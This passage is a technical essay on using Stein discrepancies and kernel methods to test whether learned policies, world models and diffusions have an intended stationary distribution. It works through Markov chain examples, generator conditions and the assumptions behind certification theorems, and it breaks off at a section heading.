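# Can a Stein discrepancy certify the long-run behaviour of a learned policy or world model?

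## Long-run behaviour as a distribution over states

A Stein discrepancy measures how badly a set of samples fits a probability distribution, or a random dynamical system that should preserve the samples' distribution. The statistician Charles Stein developed the underlying method to bound errors in the central limit theorem. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026) traces the computable version to a 2015 paper by Gorham and Mackey, who wanted to judge the output of sampling algorithms when exact averages under the desired distribution could not be computed. *Causal Modeling with Stationary Diffusions* (Lorch, Krause and Schölkopf, 2023) later used a discrepancy of this kind for training. It fits random dynamical systems to data by reducing the discrepancy toward zero, so that the fitted system preserves the distribution of the data.

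A Stein discrepancy near zero may not guarantee that a robot controller or a learned simulator will behave as its designers intended over months of operation. Long-run behaviour here means the share of time a system spends in each of its possible states, described by a probability distribution over those states.

### How a policy or a world model becomes a Markov process

In a Markov process, the present state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. The transition kernel K gives the probabilities of the next state given the current one. A deterministic system also qualifies, because its kernel puts all the probability on a single next state. The kernel must also stay the same over time, so a policy that keeps learning during deployment qualifies only if its changing parameters are included in the state.

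A policy is a rule that chooses actions from what an agent observes and remembers. If the policy has no memory and sees the environment completely, the environment's state is enough to form a Markov process. Most real policies see only part of their environment and use memory to compensate, so the state has to be chosen with care. Kara (2025), in *Learning POMDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Finite Memory*, studies policies that act on a window of recent observations and actions. The window alone is not a Markov process, because the same window can occur in different hidden states, but the window, the hidden state and the current action together form one.

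*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) describes one step of such a combined process. The policy draws an action that depends on its memory. The environment draws its next state based on the current state and that action. The policy then updates its memory using the old memory, the action and the new observation. The result is a Markov chain whose states are pairs of an environment state and a memory state. For a recurrent neural network, the memory is the vector of activations carried from one step to the next.

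A world model is a network that simulates an environment by predicting what an agent would observe next. It can run without an outside environment if its predictions are fed back as input. The state then consists of whatever the model uses to make its next prediction, such as a window of recent frames or an internal vector, together with the state of whatever supplies the actions. Text generation by a language model has the same structure. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) takes the whole context as the state. Each step appends a token, and once the window is full the oldest token drops out. With T possible tokens and a window of K tokens, the chain has on the order of Tᴷ states, a finite but very large number.

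Physical systems often call for continuous time, and there a stochastic differential equation (SDE) plays the part of the kernel:

dXₜ = f(Xₜ) dt + σ(Xₜ) dWₜ

The drift f gives the average direction and speed of motion from each state. The increments dWₜ of a Wiener process are independent Gaussian random steps, and σ sets their size. Stein tests of such systems start from the generator, an operator that gives the expected instantaneous rate of change of any function of the state.

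### Stationary distributions and the target

A distribution π is stationary if a state drawn from π still has distribution π after one step. In symbols, ∫ K(x, A) π(dx) = π(A) for every set of states A. Individual trajectories keep moving, but the proportion of them in each set stays fixed. Lorch and colleagues use the example of an SDE with drift −x and noise coefficient √2. The drift pulls the state toward zero, the noise spreads it out, and the two balance when the state has a standard normal distribution.

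Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, give an example of a two-state chain. The chain stays in state 1 with probability 0.3 and moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.7. It moves from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.4 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.6. The stationary distribution puts probability 4/11 on state 1 and 7/11 on state 2, since 4/11 × 0.3 + 7/11 × 0.4 = 4/11. If the chain starts in state 1, its state probabilities are within 0.064 of these values after one step and within 0.0064 after two.

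The target distribution, μ, is the long-run distribution that the designers want the system to have. Certification is an attempt to show that the system's actual stationary distribution is close to μ.

### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that a system "has the intended long-run behaviour" may mean that μ is stationary for the system, that μ is its only stationary distribution, that the system converges to μ from the states in which it will really start, or that it does so within a useful time. Even a very small chain can satisfy some of these conditions but not others.

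Roberts and Rosenthal use a three-state chain to show that stationarity does not imply convergence. The target gives each state probability one third. From state 1 or 2 the chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from state 3 it never leaves. The target is stationary, but a run that begins in state 1 never visits state 3, and its distribution settles to probability one half on each of states 1 and 2. Any mixture of that distribution with the one that puts all its probability on state 3 is also stationary. If state 3 is the safe one, the target can pass a test of stationarity while the deployed system spends no time in that state.

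Memory can produce the same failure in a policy. Kara points out that if a policy chooses each action by looking only at the previous one, the long-run pattern of actions depends only on the policy, not on the environment. If the policy always repeats its last action, each possible first action gives a separate long-run regime. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) makes the general point that the joint process of world and agent memory may have several stationary distributions, with the initial state determining which one it reaches, and may have none if the state space is infinite.

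A chain with a unique stationary distribution need not converge to it. Suppose a chain cycles forever from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Its only stationary distribution is uniform, but a run that starts in state 1 returns there every third step, so the distribution at a given time never settles. The share of time spent in each state does tend to one third, so the cycling is harmless if only time averages matter. It is a serious problem for someone who must predict the state at a particular time.

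Convergence can also depend on the starting state. The general convergence theorem in Roberts and Rosenthal's survey guarantees convergence from all starting states except possibly a set with zero probability under the stationary distribution. They give an example, which they credit to Charles Geyer, with states 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 is absorbing. From any other state x, the chain moves to 1 with probability 1/x² and otherwise to x + 1. The only stationary distribution puts all its probability on state 1, yet a run from state 2 has probability one half of climbing forever and never reaching state 1. Similarly, the theorem may not guarantee convergence for a robot that starts in a state with zero probability under the target distribution.

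A chain that converges to a unique stationary distribution may do so very slowly. Suppose a chain has two states and switches between them with probability one in a million per step. Its only stationary distribution is the even split, and it converges to that split from either state. But after a thousand steps it is still in its starting state with probability 0.999, and it takes about two million steps to come within 0.01 of the even split. Whether a statement about the limit is relevant to a deployment of finite length therefore depends on the mixing rate, the speed at which the influence of the starting state fades.

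Zekri and colleagues saw this in a toy language model trained on strings of zeros and ones. Its window was three tokens, so it had only 14 possible contexts. Sampling temperature controls how random the output is, and is usually set to 1. At that setting, the chain reached its stationary distribution in about 300 steps. At temperature 2 it took 30 steps, and at 0.2 it had not converged after a million.

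They also prove a convergence bound for language models in general, but it has little practical use at full scale. The bound depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps, which cannot exceed one divided by the number of full contexts. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions. The bound therefore becomes informative only after a number of steps with thousands of digits, even if the model settles much sooner.

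### Writing an intention as a distribution

In work on learned diffusions, designers most often supply the target as reference data, a set of states drawn from μ with no formula for μ. *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (2021) lists other sources of targets in reinforcement learning, including a uniform spread over states to encourage exploration, hand-scripted sketches of where an agent should go, and recordings of experts.

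A target may also be a density known only up to a constant. A designer writes down a positive function that is large where the system should spend its time, without computing the integral that would normalise it into a probability density. *Flow Matching Ergodic Coverage* (2025), which plans robot paths whose time-averaged positions match a target, lists unnormalised utility functions among the forms targets take in practice. Methods that use only the score, the gradient of the log density, don't need the constant, because the logarithm turns it into an added term whose gradient is zero.

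Often the intention is only that bad states should be rare. Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, derive policies that satisfy constraints on the proportion of time an agent spends in each state. Many distributions satisfy a rule such as "less than one per cent of the time in the loading bay", but a Stein discrepancy needs a single target μ. Someone with only such a rule must either choose one acceptable distribution as the target, and then fail other acceptable systems, or directly estimate how often the bad states occur.

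The target distribution must also be defined on the right state space. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) describes training a walking robot so that its horizontal coordinates follow a chosen distribution. But coordinates alone are rarely a Markov state, because velocities and the policy's memory also matter, and few designers have a view on how a recurrent network's activations should be distributed. The same paper allows targets that no policy could achieve. This is convenient in training, where the aim is to get as close as possible, but in certification a positive discrepancy may then reflect an unachievable target rather than a fault in the policy.

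A distribution over states does not record the order in which they are visited. The three-state cycle has the same stationary distribution when it runs backwards, and so does a process that picks one of the three states uniformly at random at each step. The difference matters if the states are "inspect", "unlock" and "enter". *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) treats requirements on sequences of events and requirements on visit frequencies as separate specifications, and studies how to find controllers that meet both. Redefining the state as a pair of consecutive states partly solves the problem, because the target distribution then covers transitions, but that target is harder to specify.

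The stationary distribution also leaves out events that happen only once. In the chain of Zekri and colleagues, every context shorter than the full window is transient. The model passes through it and never returns, so its stationary probability is zero. The stationary distribution therefore does not reflect the answer to a short question, or an accident in the first minute of a run from which the robot fully recovers. Some related work avoids this by using a different distribution. The target in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) describes the states visited during a finite episode, so matching it is not evidence about the infinite limit.

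### Comparing distributions

One way to compare two distributions is to average a function of the state, called a test function, under each and take the difference. The test function might be the battery level, or a function equal to 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. Most of the distances used with Stein discrepancies take the largest difference over some class of test functions, and they differ mainly in the class.

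A sequence of distributions converges weakly if the average of every bounded, continuous function approaches its average under the limit. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. In its simplest version, it also equals the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any function whose slope never exceeds 1. Suppose a robot sits at its station except for a fraction 1/n of the time, when it is n metres away. As n grows, its distribution converges weakly to "always at the station", because the absences become rare and a bounded function's values stay within fixed limits however far away the robot is. But the Wasserstein distance to that limit is one metre for every n.

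A kernel here is a symmetric function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two states, and is unrelated to the transition kernel. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2ℓ²) is near 1 for states much closer than the length ℓ and near 0 for states much further apart. Kernels must also be positive semi-definite, which means that the sum of wᵢwⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j is never negative for any finite set of points xᵢ and real weights wᵢ. Each kernel generates a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of the functions k(·, x) for different points x, along with the limits of such sums. The space has a norm, and for the Gaussian kernel a bound on the norm rules out functions that take very large values or change very sharply.

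The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference in averages over functions in the RKHS with norm at most 1. No search over functions is necessary, because the maximum has a closed formula:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, Y) + E k(Y, Y′)

Here X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ from the other. The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD can detect. With k(x, y) = 1 + xy + (xy)², the space contains only polynomials of degree at most 2. The MMD between a standard normal distribution and the uniform distribution on {−1, +1} is then exactly zero, since both have mean 0 and variance 1. Liu and colleagues call a kernel characteristic if a zero MMD always means that the distributions are equal. They warn that this property does not guarantee that distributions with a small MMD are close.

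### What "certify" means

Certifying a system means stating a conclusion, the assumptions under which it holds, and a bound on the error. The conclusion must specify which of the four claims is being made and about which system. The error bound must limit how far the real long-run distribution can be from the target. If the evidence comes from random samples, there must also be a bound on the probability that the whole statement is wrong.

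The two-state chain of Roberts and Rosenthal has a certificate in this sense. From either state, the next state is 1 with probability at least 0.3 and 2 with probability at least 0.6. These minimum probabilities add up to 0.9. It follows from a classical theorem in their survey that, after n steps from any starting state, the probability of any event differs from its stationary value by at most (1 − 0.9)ⁿ. After two steps this bound is 0.01, and the true error is about 0.006. The only substantive assumption is that the four transition probabilities are correct. For a learned system, the corresponding minimums are taken over every state the system could occupy, and a finite set of rollouts visits only some of those states.

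## How a Stein discrepancy tests stationarity

If a system starts in a state drawn from a stationary distribution, the average of every function of its state stays constant. For example, the expected battery level and the probability of a collision do not change. If any such average changes, the starting distribution is not stationary.

Stein discrepancies turn this fact into a number in two ways. The dynamics-side test starts the learned system from the target μ and measures how fast averages begin to change. The sample-side test uses a separate reference process that preserves μ by construction, and checks whether averages would stay constant if that process started from the states the learned system visits.

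### From the normal distribution to Markov processes

According to *Stein's (magic) method* (2014), Stein was dissatisfied with the existing proofs of a version of the central limit theorem and devised one without the usual Fourier analysis for a lecture course at Stanford. *A bound for the error in the normal approximation to the distribution* (Stein, 1972) contains the first published version of the method, for sums of dependent random variables.

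The method relies on an identity. If X has a standard normal distribution, then

E[g′(X) − X g(X)] = 0

for every smooth function g that does not grow too fast. With g(x) = x, the identity gives E[X²] = 1, and with g(x) = x³ it gives E[X⁴] = 3E[X²] = 3. Any other distribution violates the identity for some g, and the size of the violation indicates how far that distribution is from normal.

Between 1988 and 1991, the probabilists Barbour and Götze found a general source of such identities. If a Markov process preserves a distribution, its generator turns test functions into functions whose average under that distribution is zero. In econometrics, Scheinkman and Hansen used generators in *Back to the Future* (1995) to derive moment conditions, which are equations that certain averages must satisfy if a model is correct. They used these conditions to estimate and test models of continuous-time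 processes from observations at separate times. This was close to a dynamics-side test, but econometricians usually worked with a few hand-picked test functions.

Gorham and Mackey's 2015 discrepancy was the largest violation over a class of functions, which a computer could find by linear programming. A year later, two groups, one led by Chwialkowski and the other by Liu, replaced the linear program with a closed formula. In *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels* (2017), Gorham and Mackey trace that formula to earlier work by Oates and co-authors on kernels with mean zero.

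### The generator condition

From here on, b denotes the drift of a stochastic differential equation, so that f can denote a test function, while σ still sets the size of the noise. Over a short time h, a state x moves by an amount Δ that is approximately b(x)h plus a Gaussian random step with mean zero and covariance hσσᵀ. A Taylor expansion gives the effect on f:

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·Δ + ½ Δᵀ∇²f(x)Δ

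Here ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaged over the noise, the first-order term becomes h b(x)·∇f(x). The noise also contributes to the second-order term, because the average square of a random step is proportional to h rather than h². Dividing the total change by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the generator:

Lf(x) = b(x)·∇f(x) + ½ tr(σ(x)σ(x)ᵀ∇²f(x))

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the starting state has distribution μ, the average of f initially changes at the rate E[Lf(X)], with X drawn from μ. A stationary μ must therefore satisfy

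E[Lf(X)] = 0 for every test function f.

The converse also holds if the class of test functions is rich enough and the drift and noise satisfy certain conditions. Each term depends on b, σ and f at a single state, so checking the condition does not require simulating trajectories.

A linear model of one variable shows how this works:

dXₜ = −θ(Xₜ − m) dt + σ dWₜ

The constant θ > 0 sets how strongly the drift pulls the state towards m. The model's stationary distribution is normal with mean m and variance σ²/(2θ). Suppose the target is the standard normal distribution, N(0, 1). For f(x) = x, the generator gives −θ(x − m), whose average under the target is θm. For f(x) = x², it gives −2θx(x − m) + σ², whose average is σ² − 2θ. The first average is zero only if the model's mean matches the target's, and the second only if its variance does. With θ = 1, m = 0 and σ = 1, the second average is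 −1. If this model started from the target distribution, its variance would begin to fall from 1 at a rate of 1 per unit of time and would approach ½.

Two test functions are not enough for a more flexible model. Suppose the drift is −x³/3 and the noise coefficient is √2. Under the standard normal, the average of Lf is zero for f(x) = x and x², and also for x³. But the model's stationary density is proportional to exp(−x⁴/12), which is not normal. Using f(x) = x⁴ exposes the error, because the average is then −8. A general test therefore has to search a large class of functions, and kernels provide a formula for that search.

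### The sample-side test

The sample-side test needs a reference process that preserves μ. If μ has a positive, differentiable density p, one such process is the Langevin diffusion:

dXₜ = ∇log p(Xₜ) dt + √2 dWₜ

The drift moves the state towards higher density and the noise spreads it out. The generator of this process is Δf + ∇log p·∇f, where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each coordinate. It depends on f only through its gradient. In their 2015 paper, Gorham and Mackey replaced this gradient with a general vector field g, which assigns a vector to each state. The result is the Langevin Stein operator:

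Tg(x) = ∇·g(x) + s(x)·g(x)

Here s = ∇log p is the score, and the divergence ∇·g is the sum of each component's derivative with respect to its own coordinate.

The average of Tg under μ is zero because p multiplied by Tg equals ∇·(pg). The integral of a divergence over a region is the net flow out through its boundary, and this flow tends to zero as the region grows if pg decays fast enough. Liu and colleagues prove that the average is zero whenever g is differentiable and both g and Tg have finite average size under μ. For a standard normal target in one dimension, the score is −x and Tg is g′(x) − xg(x), as in Stein's original identity.

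If the state space has hard limits, such as the end stops of a robot's joints, the flow through the boundary may be nonzero. Liu and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to allow only vector fields with no component across the boundary, and the other is to adapt the operator to the region.

Let Q be the distribution of states in the learned system's rollouts. A Stein discrepancy is the largest value of |E[Tg(X)]|, with X drawn from Q, over a class of vector fields g. The class must limit the size of g, since doubling g doubles the expectation. In the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), each component gᵢ lies in the RKHS of a kernel k, and the squared RKHS norms sum to at most 1.

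The closed formula follows from the reproducing property of an RKHS, which expresses the value of a function at a point as an inner product: gᵢ(x) = ⟨gᵢ, k(x, ·)⟩. Derivatives of gᵢ are inner products with derivatives of k in the same way. The average of Tg is therefore the sum over i of ⟨gᵢ, rᵢ⟩, where

rᵢ = E[sᵢ(X)k(X, ·) + ∂k(X, ·)/∂Xᵢ]

An inner product with a function of norm 1 is largest when that function is proportional to the one it is paired with, so the maximum is the norm of r = (r₁, …, r_d). Squaring this norm gives an average over two independent draws from Q:

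KSD² = E[k_μ(X, X′)]

k_μ(x, y) = s(x)·s(y) k(x, y) + s(x)·∇ᵧk(x, y) + s(y)·∇ₓk(x, y) + ∇ₓ·∇ᵧk(x, y)

The function k_μ is the Stein kernel. For n recorded states, KSD² is the average of k_μ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all n² pairs, including each state paired with itself. As Gorham and Mackey point out, the KSD is the MMD between Q and μ with k_μ as the kernel. Two of the three terms in the usual MMD formula vanish because k_μ averages to zero under μ, so computing the KSD requires no samples from μ.

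For a standard normal target and a Gaussian kernel of length 1, the Stein kernel is

k_μ(x, y) = (1 + xy − 2(x − y)²) exp(−(x − y)²/2)

Two samples at −1 and +1 give KSD² ≈ 0.46. Two samples at 0 give 1 because they have the right mean but no spread, and two samples at 3 give 10.

Gorham and Mackey make no assumptions about where the sample points come from, so the learned system can be a black box as long as its states can be recorded. However, the target must have a computable score. If the target is available only as a set of reference states, its score has to be estimated, which adds a source of error.

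Scores also require continuous states. For discrete states, such as the contexts of a language model, Liu and colleagues describe operators that use probability ratios instead. One version sums √(p(y)/p(x)) (g(y) − g(x)) over the neighbours y of a state x. Averaging over the target p gives each pair the weight √(p(x)p(y)), which is the same in both directions, so the contributions cancel and the average is zero. Like the score, the ratios do not depend on the normalising constant.

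### The dynamics-side test

Lorch and colleagues reversed the roles of the operator and the samples. In their kernel deviation from stationarity (KDS), the samples come from the target and the operator is the generator of the learned model. The test functions f have a single component and an RKHS norm of at most 1. The same argument as for the KSD shows that the largest value of E[Lf(X)], with X drawn from μ, is the norm of the function E[Lₓk(X, ·)]. The KDS is the square of that norm:

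KDS = E[Lₓ Lₓ′ k(X, X′)]

Here X and X′ are independent draws from μ, and the subscripts show which argument of k each generator acts on. Given N reference states, the estimate is the average of LₓLₓ′k over all pairs of different states. Leaving out pairs of a state with itself makes the estimate unbiased, but it can then be slightly negative.

The formula uses only the model's drift and noise at the reference states. If neural networks supply b and σ, gradient descent can adjust their weights to reduce the KDS without running the model or differentiating through a trajectory. But each generator contains second derivatives, so the formula involves fourth derivatives of the kernel. With d variables and a full noise matrix, computing the highest-order part directly means summing d⁴ terms for each pair of samples.

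Bleile, Lumpp and Drton (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Stationary Diffusions with Stein-type Discrepancies*, reduce this cost with the substitution that produced the Langevin Stein operator. They replace ∇f in the model's generator with a general vector field g, and double the result:

Sg(x) = 2b(x)·g(x) + tr(a(x)∇g(x)), with a = σσᵀ

The Stein-type KDS (SKDS) is the square of the largest average of Sg under μ, over vector fields with norm at most 1. Its closed formula is

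SKDS = E[4 b(X)·b(X′) k + 2 b(X)·a(X′)∇ₓ′k + 2 b(X′)·a(X)∇ₓk + tr(a(X)a(X′)∇ₓ∇ₓ′k)]

where k and its derivatives take the arguments X and X′. This formula needs only second derivatives of the kernel.

The saving has a drawback, because general vector fields include rotating fields, which are not gradients. Take a model in the plane with drift −x + ωJx and noise coefficient √2, where J turns a vector by 90 degrees and ω is the speed of rotation. The standard normal distribution is stationary for every ω, since rotating a round distribution leaves it unchanged, so the KDS is zero. But for the rotating field g(x) = Jx, the average of Sg is 4ω. Multiplying g by a factor that decays with distance from the origin keeps the average nonzero, so the problem does not depend on g being unbounded.

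The SKDS therefore rejects this model whenever ω is not zero, even though the model preserves the target exactly. Bleile and colleagues identify the missing term as tr(c∇g), where the matrix c describes circulation in the stationary state. This term would cancel the 4ω in the example, but calculating c requires the model's stationary density, which is usually unknown. Without the term, the SKDS is suited only to reversible diffusions, which look statistically the same when run backwards. A walking gait or a patrol route has a direction, so the SKDS could reject a correct model of either.

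### The two directions compared

| | Sample-side test (KSD) | Dynamics-side test (KDS or SKDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of samples | Rollouts of the learned system | The target μ |
| Source of the operator | The score of μ | The learned model's drift and noise |
| Main requirements | A computable score and long rollouts | Reference states from μ and access to the model's equations |
| Not needed | The model's equations or samples from μ | Rollouts or a density for μ |
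| Quantity measured | Mismatch between visited states and μ | Initial rate of change of averages, starting from μ |

The linear model makes the last row concrete. Under its N(0, 1) target, Stein's identity gives E[Xf′(X)] = E[f″(X)], which simplifies the generator condition to

E[Lf(X)] = θm E[f′(X)] + (½σ² − θ) E[f″(X)]

With a Gaussian kernel of length 1, the remaining averages can be worked out by hand:

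KDS = [θ²m² + (½σ² − θ)²] / (3√3)

For the sample-side test, suppose the rollouts have reached the model's stationary distribution, with mean m and variance v = σ²/2θ. The same kernel then gives

KSD² = m²/√(1 + 2v) + (1 − v)²/(1 + 2v)^{3/2}

Both expressions are zero only when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, but the KDS also depends on the speed of the dynamics. Let m = 1, θ = 1 and σ² = 2, so that the variance is right and the mean is wrong. Then KSD² is about 0.58 and the KDS is about 0.19. If the model runs a hundred times more slowly, with θ = 0.01 and σ² = 0.02, its stationary distribution and KSD² stay the same, but the KDS falls by a factor of 10,000, to about 0.00002.

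Slowing a diffusion by a factor s divides its generator by s and the KDS by s². Training could therefore reduce the KDS by slowing the model down instead of correcting it. Lorch and colleagues prevent this by fixing the scale of some parameters, and Bleile and colleagues fix the speed. For certification, a KDS value means little unless we also know how fast the system moves.

The slow model also shows why the sample-side test needs long rollouts. Suppose the rollouts start from states drawn from N(0, 1) and last 10 units of time. The distribution of final states then has mean 0.095 and variance 1, so KSD² is about 0.005. The rollouts are too short to reveal most of the error in the long-run mean.

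The two tests also use different states. The KSD uses states the learned system reached, while the KDS evaluates the model only at states drawn from μ. A serious fault in the drift at states that μ almost never produces will have little effect on the KDS, even if the deployed system starts there.

### Systems that move in discrete steps

Most policies and world models advance in steps and have no generator. The discrete-time counterpart uses the transition kernel K. Let Kg(x) be the average of g over the next state when the current state is x. The operator is then

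Kg(x) − g(x)

which is the expected change in g over one step. If μ is stationary, the average of this change under μ is zero.

The corresponding kernel discrepancy has a simple form. Write μK for the distribution of the state one step after a start from μ. The average of Kg − g under μ is the average of g under μK minus its average under μ. The largest such difference over functions with RKHS norm at most 1 is by definition an MMD:

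max E[Kg(X) − g(X)] = MMD(μK, μ)

The dynamics-side kernel discrepancy in discrete time is therefore the MMD between the target and the target pushed one step forward.

Suppose the designers want an even split between the states of Roberts and Rosenthal's two-state chain. One step changes the probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.35 and 0.65. With a kernel equal to 1 when two states are the same and 0 otherwise, the MMD² between the distributions before and after the step is the sum of the squared differences, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. A step leaves the chain's true stationary distribution unchanged, so the discrepancy for that distribution is zero.

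Liu and colleagues call the general operator impractical because Kg(x) is an integral over all possible next states and usually cannot be computed. They make an exception for discrete chains with few possible next states, where the integral is a short sum. A world model that predicts video frames has far too many possible next states for that exception to apply.

A simulator avoids the integral, because estimating the MMD requires only samples. Draw states x₁, …, xₙ from μ, place the simulator in each one, and run it for one step to obtain y₁, …, yₙ. Then average the following quantity over all pairs with i ≠ j:

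k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

This average is an unbiased estimate of MMD². One next state from each start is enough, because the squared norm of a mean equals the expected inner product of two independent draws, and each pair of starts supplies two such draws. The estimate does not use the simulator's transition probabilities or any derivatives.

Liu and colleagues object to the MMD for a separate reason. It requires exact samples from the target, but they want to judge samplers for targets that are hard to sample from. This objection does not apply when designers specify the target as reference data.

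The tester must place the simulator in complete states drawn from μ. For a recurrent world model, a complete state includes the hidden vector, which recordings of a real environment do not contain. For a physical robot, the tester would have to reset the robot to each reference state. Logged transitions can replace these resets only if the policy being tested produced them and their starting states follow μ.

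The discrete and continuous versions agree when the steps are short. If a diffusion runs for a small time h, the expected change in f is approximately hLf, so the MMD is approximately h√KDS. A very short step therefore gives a small discrepancy even when the target is badly wrong. Comparing μ with the distribution reached from it after n steps can make a slow drift easier to detect, and the same estimator works if each yᵢ is the state after n steps. This requires n simulator steps for each reference state instead of one.

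## Theorems about a discrepancy of exactly zero

Lorch and colleagues write that a KDS of zero "can guarantee stability and act as a certificate", even for complex models. By stability they mean that the learned diffusion has a stationary distribution. For a linear drift a + Bx, the test is simple: every eigenvalue of B must have a negative real part. A neural network drift has no comparable test, so a certificate that covers both would be useful.

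The claim relies on a theorem about the exact discrepancy, which averages over the whole target distribution rather than a finite sample. The theorem therefore describes the most that the test could establish.

### The KDS theorem and its assumptions

The theorem uses a Matérn kernel. Matérn kernels resemble the Gaussian kernel, but their RKHS contains rougher functions, and a parameter ν controls how rough. Lorch and colleagues assume ν > 2, which makes the kernel smooth enough for the four derivatives in the KDS formula. They also make three assumptions about the model:

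- The drift b and the noise σ are bounded.
- Both are Lipschitz continuous, so between any two states they change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance.
- The matrix σσᵀ is positive definite at every state, so the noise pushes in every direction.

Under these assumptions, a density μ is stationary for the diffusion if and only if the KDS is zero.

The hard part of the proof is showing that the class of test functions is large enough. Let u(x) be the average of f(Xₜ) for a process that starts at x. If the process starts from μ instead, the average of f at time t changes at the rate E[Lu(X)], with X drawn from μ. The average of f therefore stays constant only if the generator condition holds for u as well as for f. Even if f is zero outside a bounded region, u usually is not, because the process can enter that region from anywhere.

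A core of the generator L solves this problem. A core is a set of functions that can approximate every function g on which L acts, with L applied to the approximations also close to Lg. If the generator condition holds on a core, it holds for u by taking limits. Lorch and colleagues use Ethier and Kurtz's classical result that, under the three assumptions above, the smooth functions that vanish outside a bounded region form a core. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel contains all of these functions, so if the KDS is zero, the condition holds on a core and μ must be stationary.

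This proof does not cover the Gaussian kernel, which Lorch et al. and Bleile et al. use in experiments. Every function in the Gaussian kernel's RKHS is analytic, and an analytic function that vanishes on an open region vanishes everywhere. The RKHS therefore contains none of the core functions except zero.

A Fourier argument closes this gap. The KDS is the squared norm of the function r(y) = E[Lₓk(X, y)]. For a kernel that depends only on x − y, r is the convolution of the kernel with the initial rate of change of the density under the model. The Fourier transform turns this convolution into a product, and the transform of a Gaussian kernel is never zero, so if r is zero, the initial rate of change must be zero. The generator condition then holds for every core function. The argument requires only that b and σσᵀ have finite average size under μ.

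### Unbounded drifts and escape to infinity

Boundedness is a more serious restriction. If a one-dimensional model has noise coefficient √2 and a drift b whose size is at most M, its stationary density p satisfies p′ = bp, so p(x) is at least p(0)exp(−M|x|). A normal density eventually falls below this bound. The theorem therefore excludes every one-dimensional model with this noise coefficient that preserves a normal distribution, including the model with drift −x that Lorch and colleagues use as their first example.

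They suggest that the theorem extends informally to continuous drifts and noise, because continuous functions can be unbounded only far from the origin, where a stationary system rarely is. Bleile and colleagues make the same argument for their own theorem and acknowledge that the models they train violate its boundedness assumption.

The argument assumes that the system is stationary, which is what the certificate should establish. It also ignores the possibility that the drift grows as fast as the probability shrinks. Take the model

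dXₜ = (−2Xₜ + c exp(Xₜ²)) dt + √2 dWₜ

with c > 0, and let the target density be p(x) = exp(−x²)/√π. The Langevin diffusion for this target has drift −2x, so that part of the drift contributes nothing to the average of Lf. The extra term contributes

∫ c exp(x²) f′(x) p(x) dx = (c/√π) ∫ f′(x) dx

which is zero for every smooth f that vanishes outside a bounded interval. The generator condition therefore holds on all the functions that served as a core in the proof. With a Gaussian kernel, the integral of the kernel's derivative is also zero, so r is zero and so is the KDS.

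Yet the model has no stationary distribution. Once x is large, the drift is so strong that the state reaches infinity in finite time. This is called explosion, and it happens with probability one from every starting point.

The probability flux explains the contradiction. With noise coefficient √2, the flux is J = bp − p′, the net rate at which probability passes a point from left to right. In this model J equals c/√π everywhere. Probability leaves at +∞ at that rate and would have to enter at −∞ at the same rate to keep the density constant. A test function that vanishes outside a bounded interval cannot detect either flow. The target is stationary only for a different process that reappears at −∞ each time it escapes. Each circuit would take √π/c units of time on average, or about 177 for c = 0.01. A simulation of the original model could look correct for a long time before it escaped.

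The example breaks the boundedness assumption, but it also breaks a weaker condition. The drift is not integrable under the target, because bp tends to the constant c/√π and E|b(X)| is infinite. In one dimension with this noise, integrability is enough to restore the conclusion. The generator condition forces J to be constant, and integrating p′ = bp − J gives

p(x) = p(0) + ∫₀ˣ b(y)p(y) dy − Jx

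If b is integrable under p, the integral stays bounded. Any nonzero J would then make p negative when x is far enough out in one direction, so J must be zero. A one-dimensional diffusion with zero flux and a normalisable density does not explode, and the density is stationary.

Wilhelm Stannat has studied conditions of this kind in any number of dimensions, as have Vladimir Bogachev, Nicolai Krylov, Michael Röckner and Stanislav Shaposhnikov. If the coefficients are smooth and there is noise in every direction, it is enough to rule out explosion, meaning that no run escapes to infinity in finite time. If we start the process from μ and discard each run when it leaves a large ball, then by a comparison argument the density of the surviving runs never exceeds the density of μ. This holds however large the ball is, so no region ever becomes more probable than it is under μ. Without explosion,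 the probabilities still add up to one, so no region can become less probable either.

Lipschitz continuity already rules out explosion, because a Lipschitz drift grows at most linearly with distance. Liu and colleagues describe all the diffusions that preserve a positive density p when the drift and noise are smooth and grow at most linearly. With a = σσᵀ, the drift must have the form

b = (1/2p) ∇·(pa) + h, where ∇·(ph) = 0

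The first term balances the noise, and h moves probability without letting it build up anywhere. The exploding drift fits this formula with h = c exp(x²) and violates only the growth condition.

The informal extension therefore holds for Lipschitz drifts but not for all continuous ones. Lorch and colleagues assume Lipschitz continuity throughout, and the models in both papers satisfy it. Their drifts are either linear or a bounded sigmoid network minus x, and their noise does not depend on the state. For these models, an exact KDS of zero shows that a smooth target with a finite mean is stationary.

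### When noise makes the stationary distribution unique

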